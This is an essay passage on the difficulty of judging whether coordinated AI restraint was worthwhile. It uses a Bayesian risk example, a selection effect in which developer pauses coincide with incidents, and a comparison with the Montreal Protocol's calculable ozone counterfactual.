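Suppose that if AI is dangerous, the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent without coordination and 10 per cent with it, and that if AI is not dangerous, there is no risk. The world coordinates and no catastrophe occurs. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that AI was dangerous should now be 89 per cent sure, and a sceptic who began 10 per cent sure should now be 9 per cent sure. They still disagree almost completely about whether the restraint was worthwhile, and the sceptic has a good argument for ending it.

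Comparing cautious developers with careless ones could also be misleading. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and also had the Hugging Face break-in, but the break-in led to the first pause. If developers hold back mainly when they see danger, restraint will tend to coincide with trouble and look less useful than it is.

The Montreal Protocol avoided most of this problem because scientists could calculate what further CFC emissions would have done to the ozone layer. Nobody can do that for AI, and more years without a disaster would not alone make it possible. It might become possible if safety research advanced far enough for people to safely examine the designs that earlier developers chose not to build and work out what those systems would probably have done.
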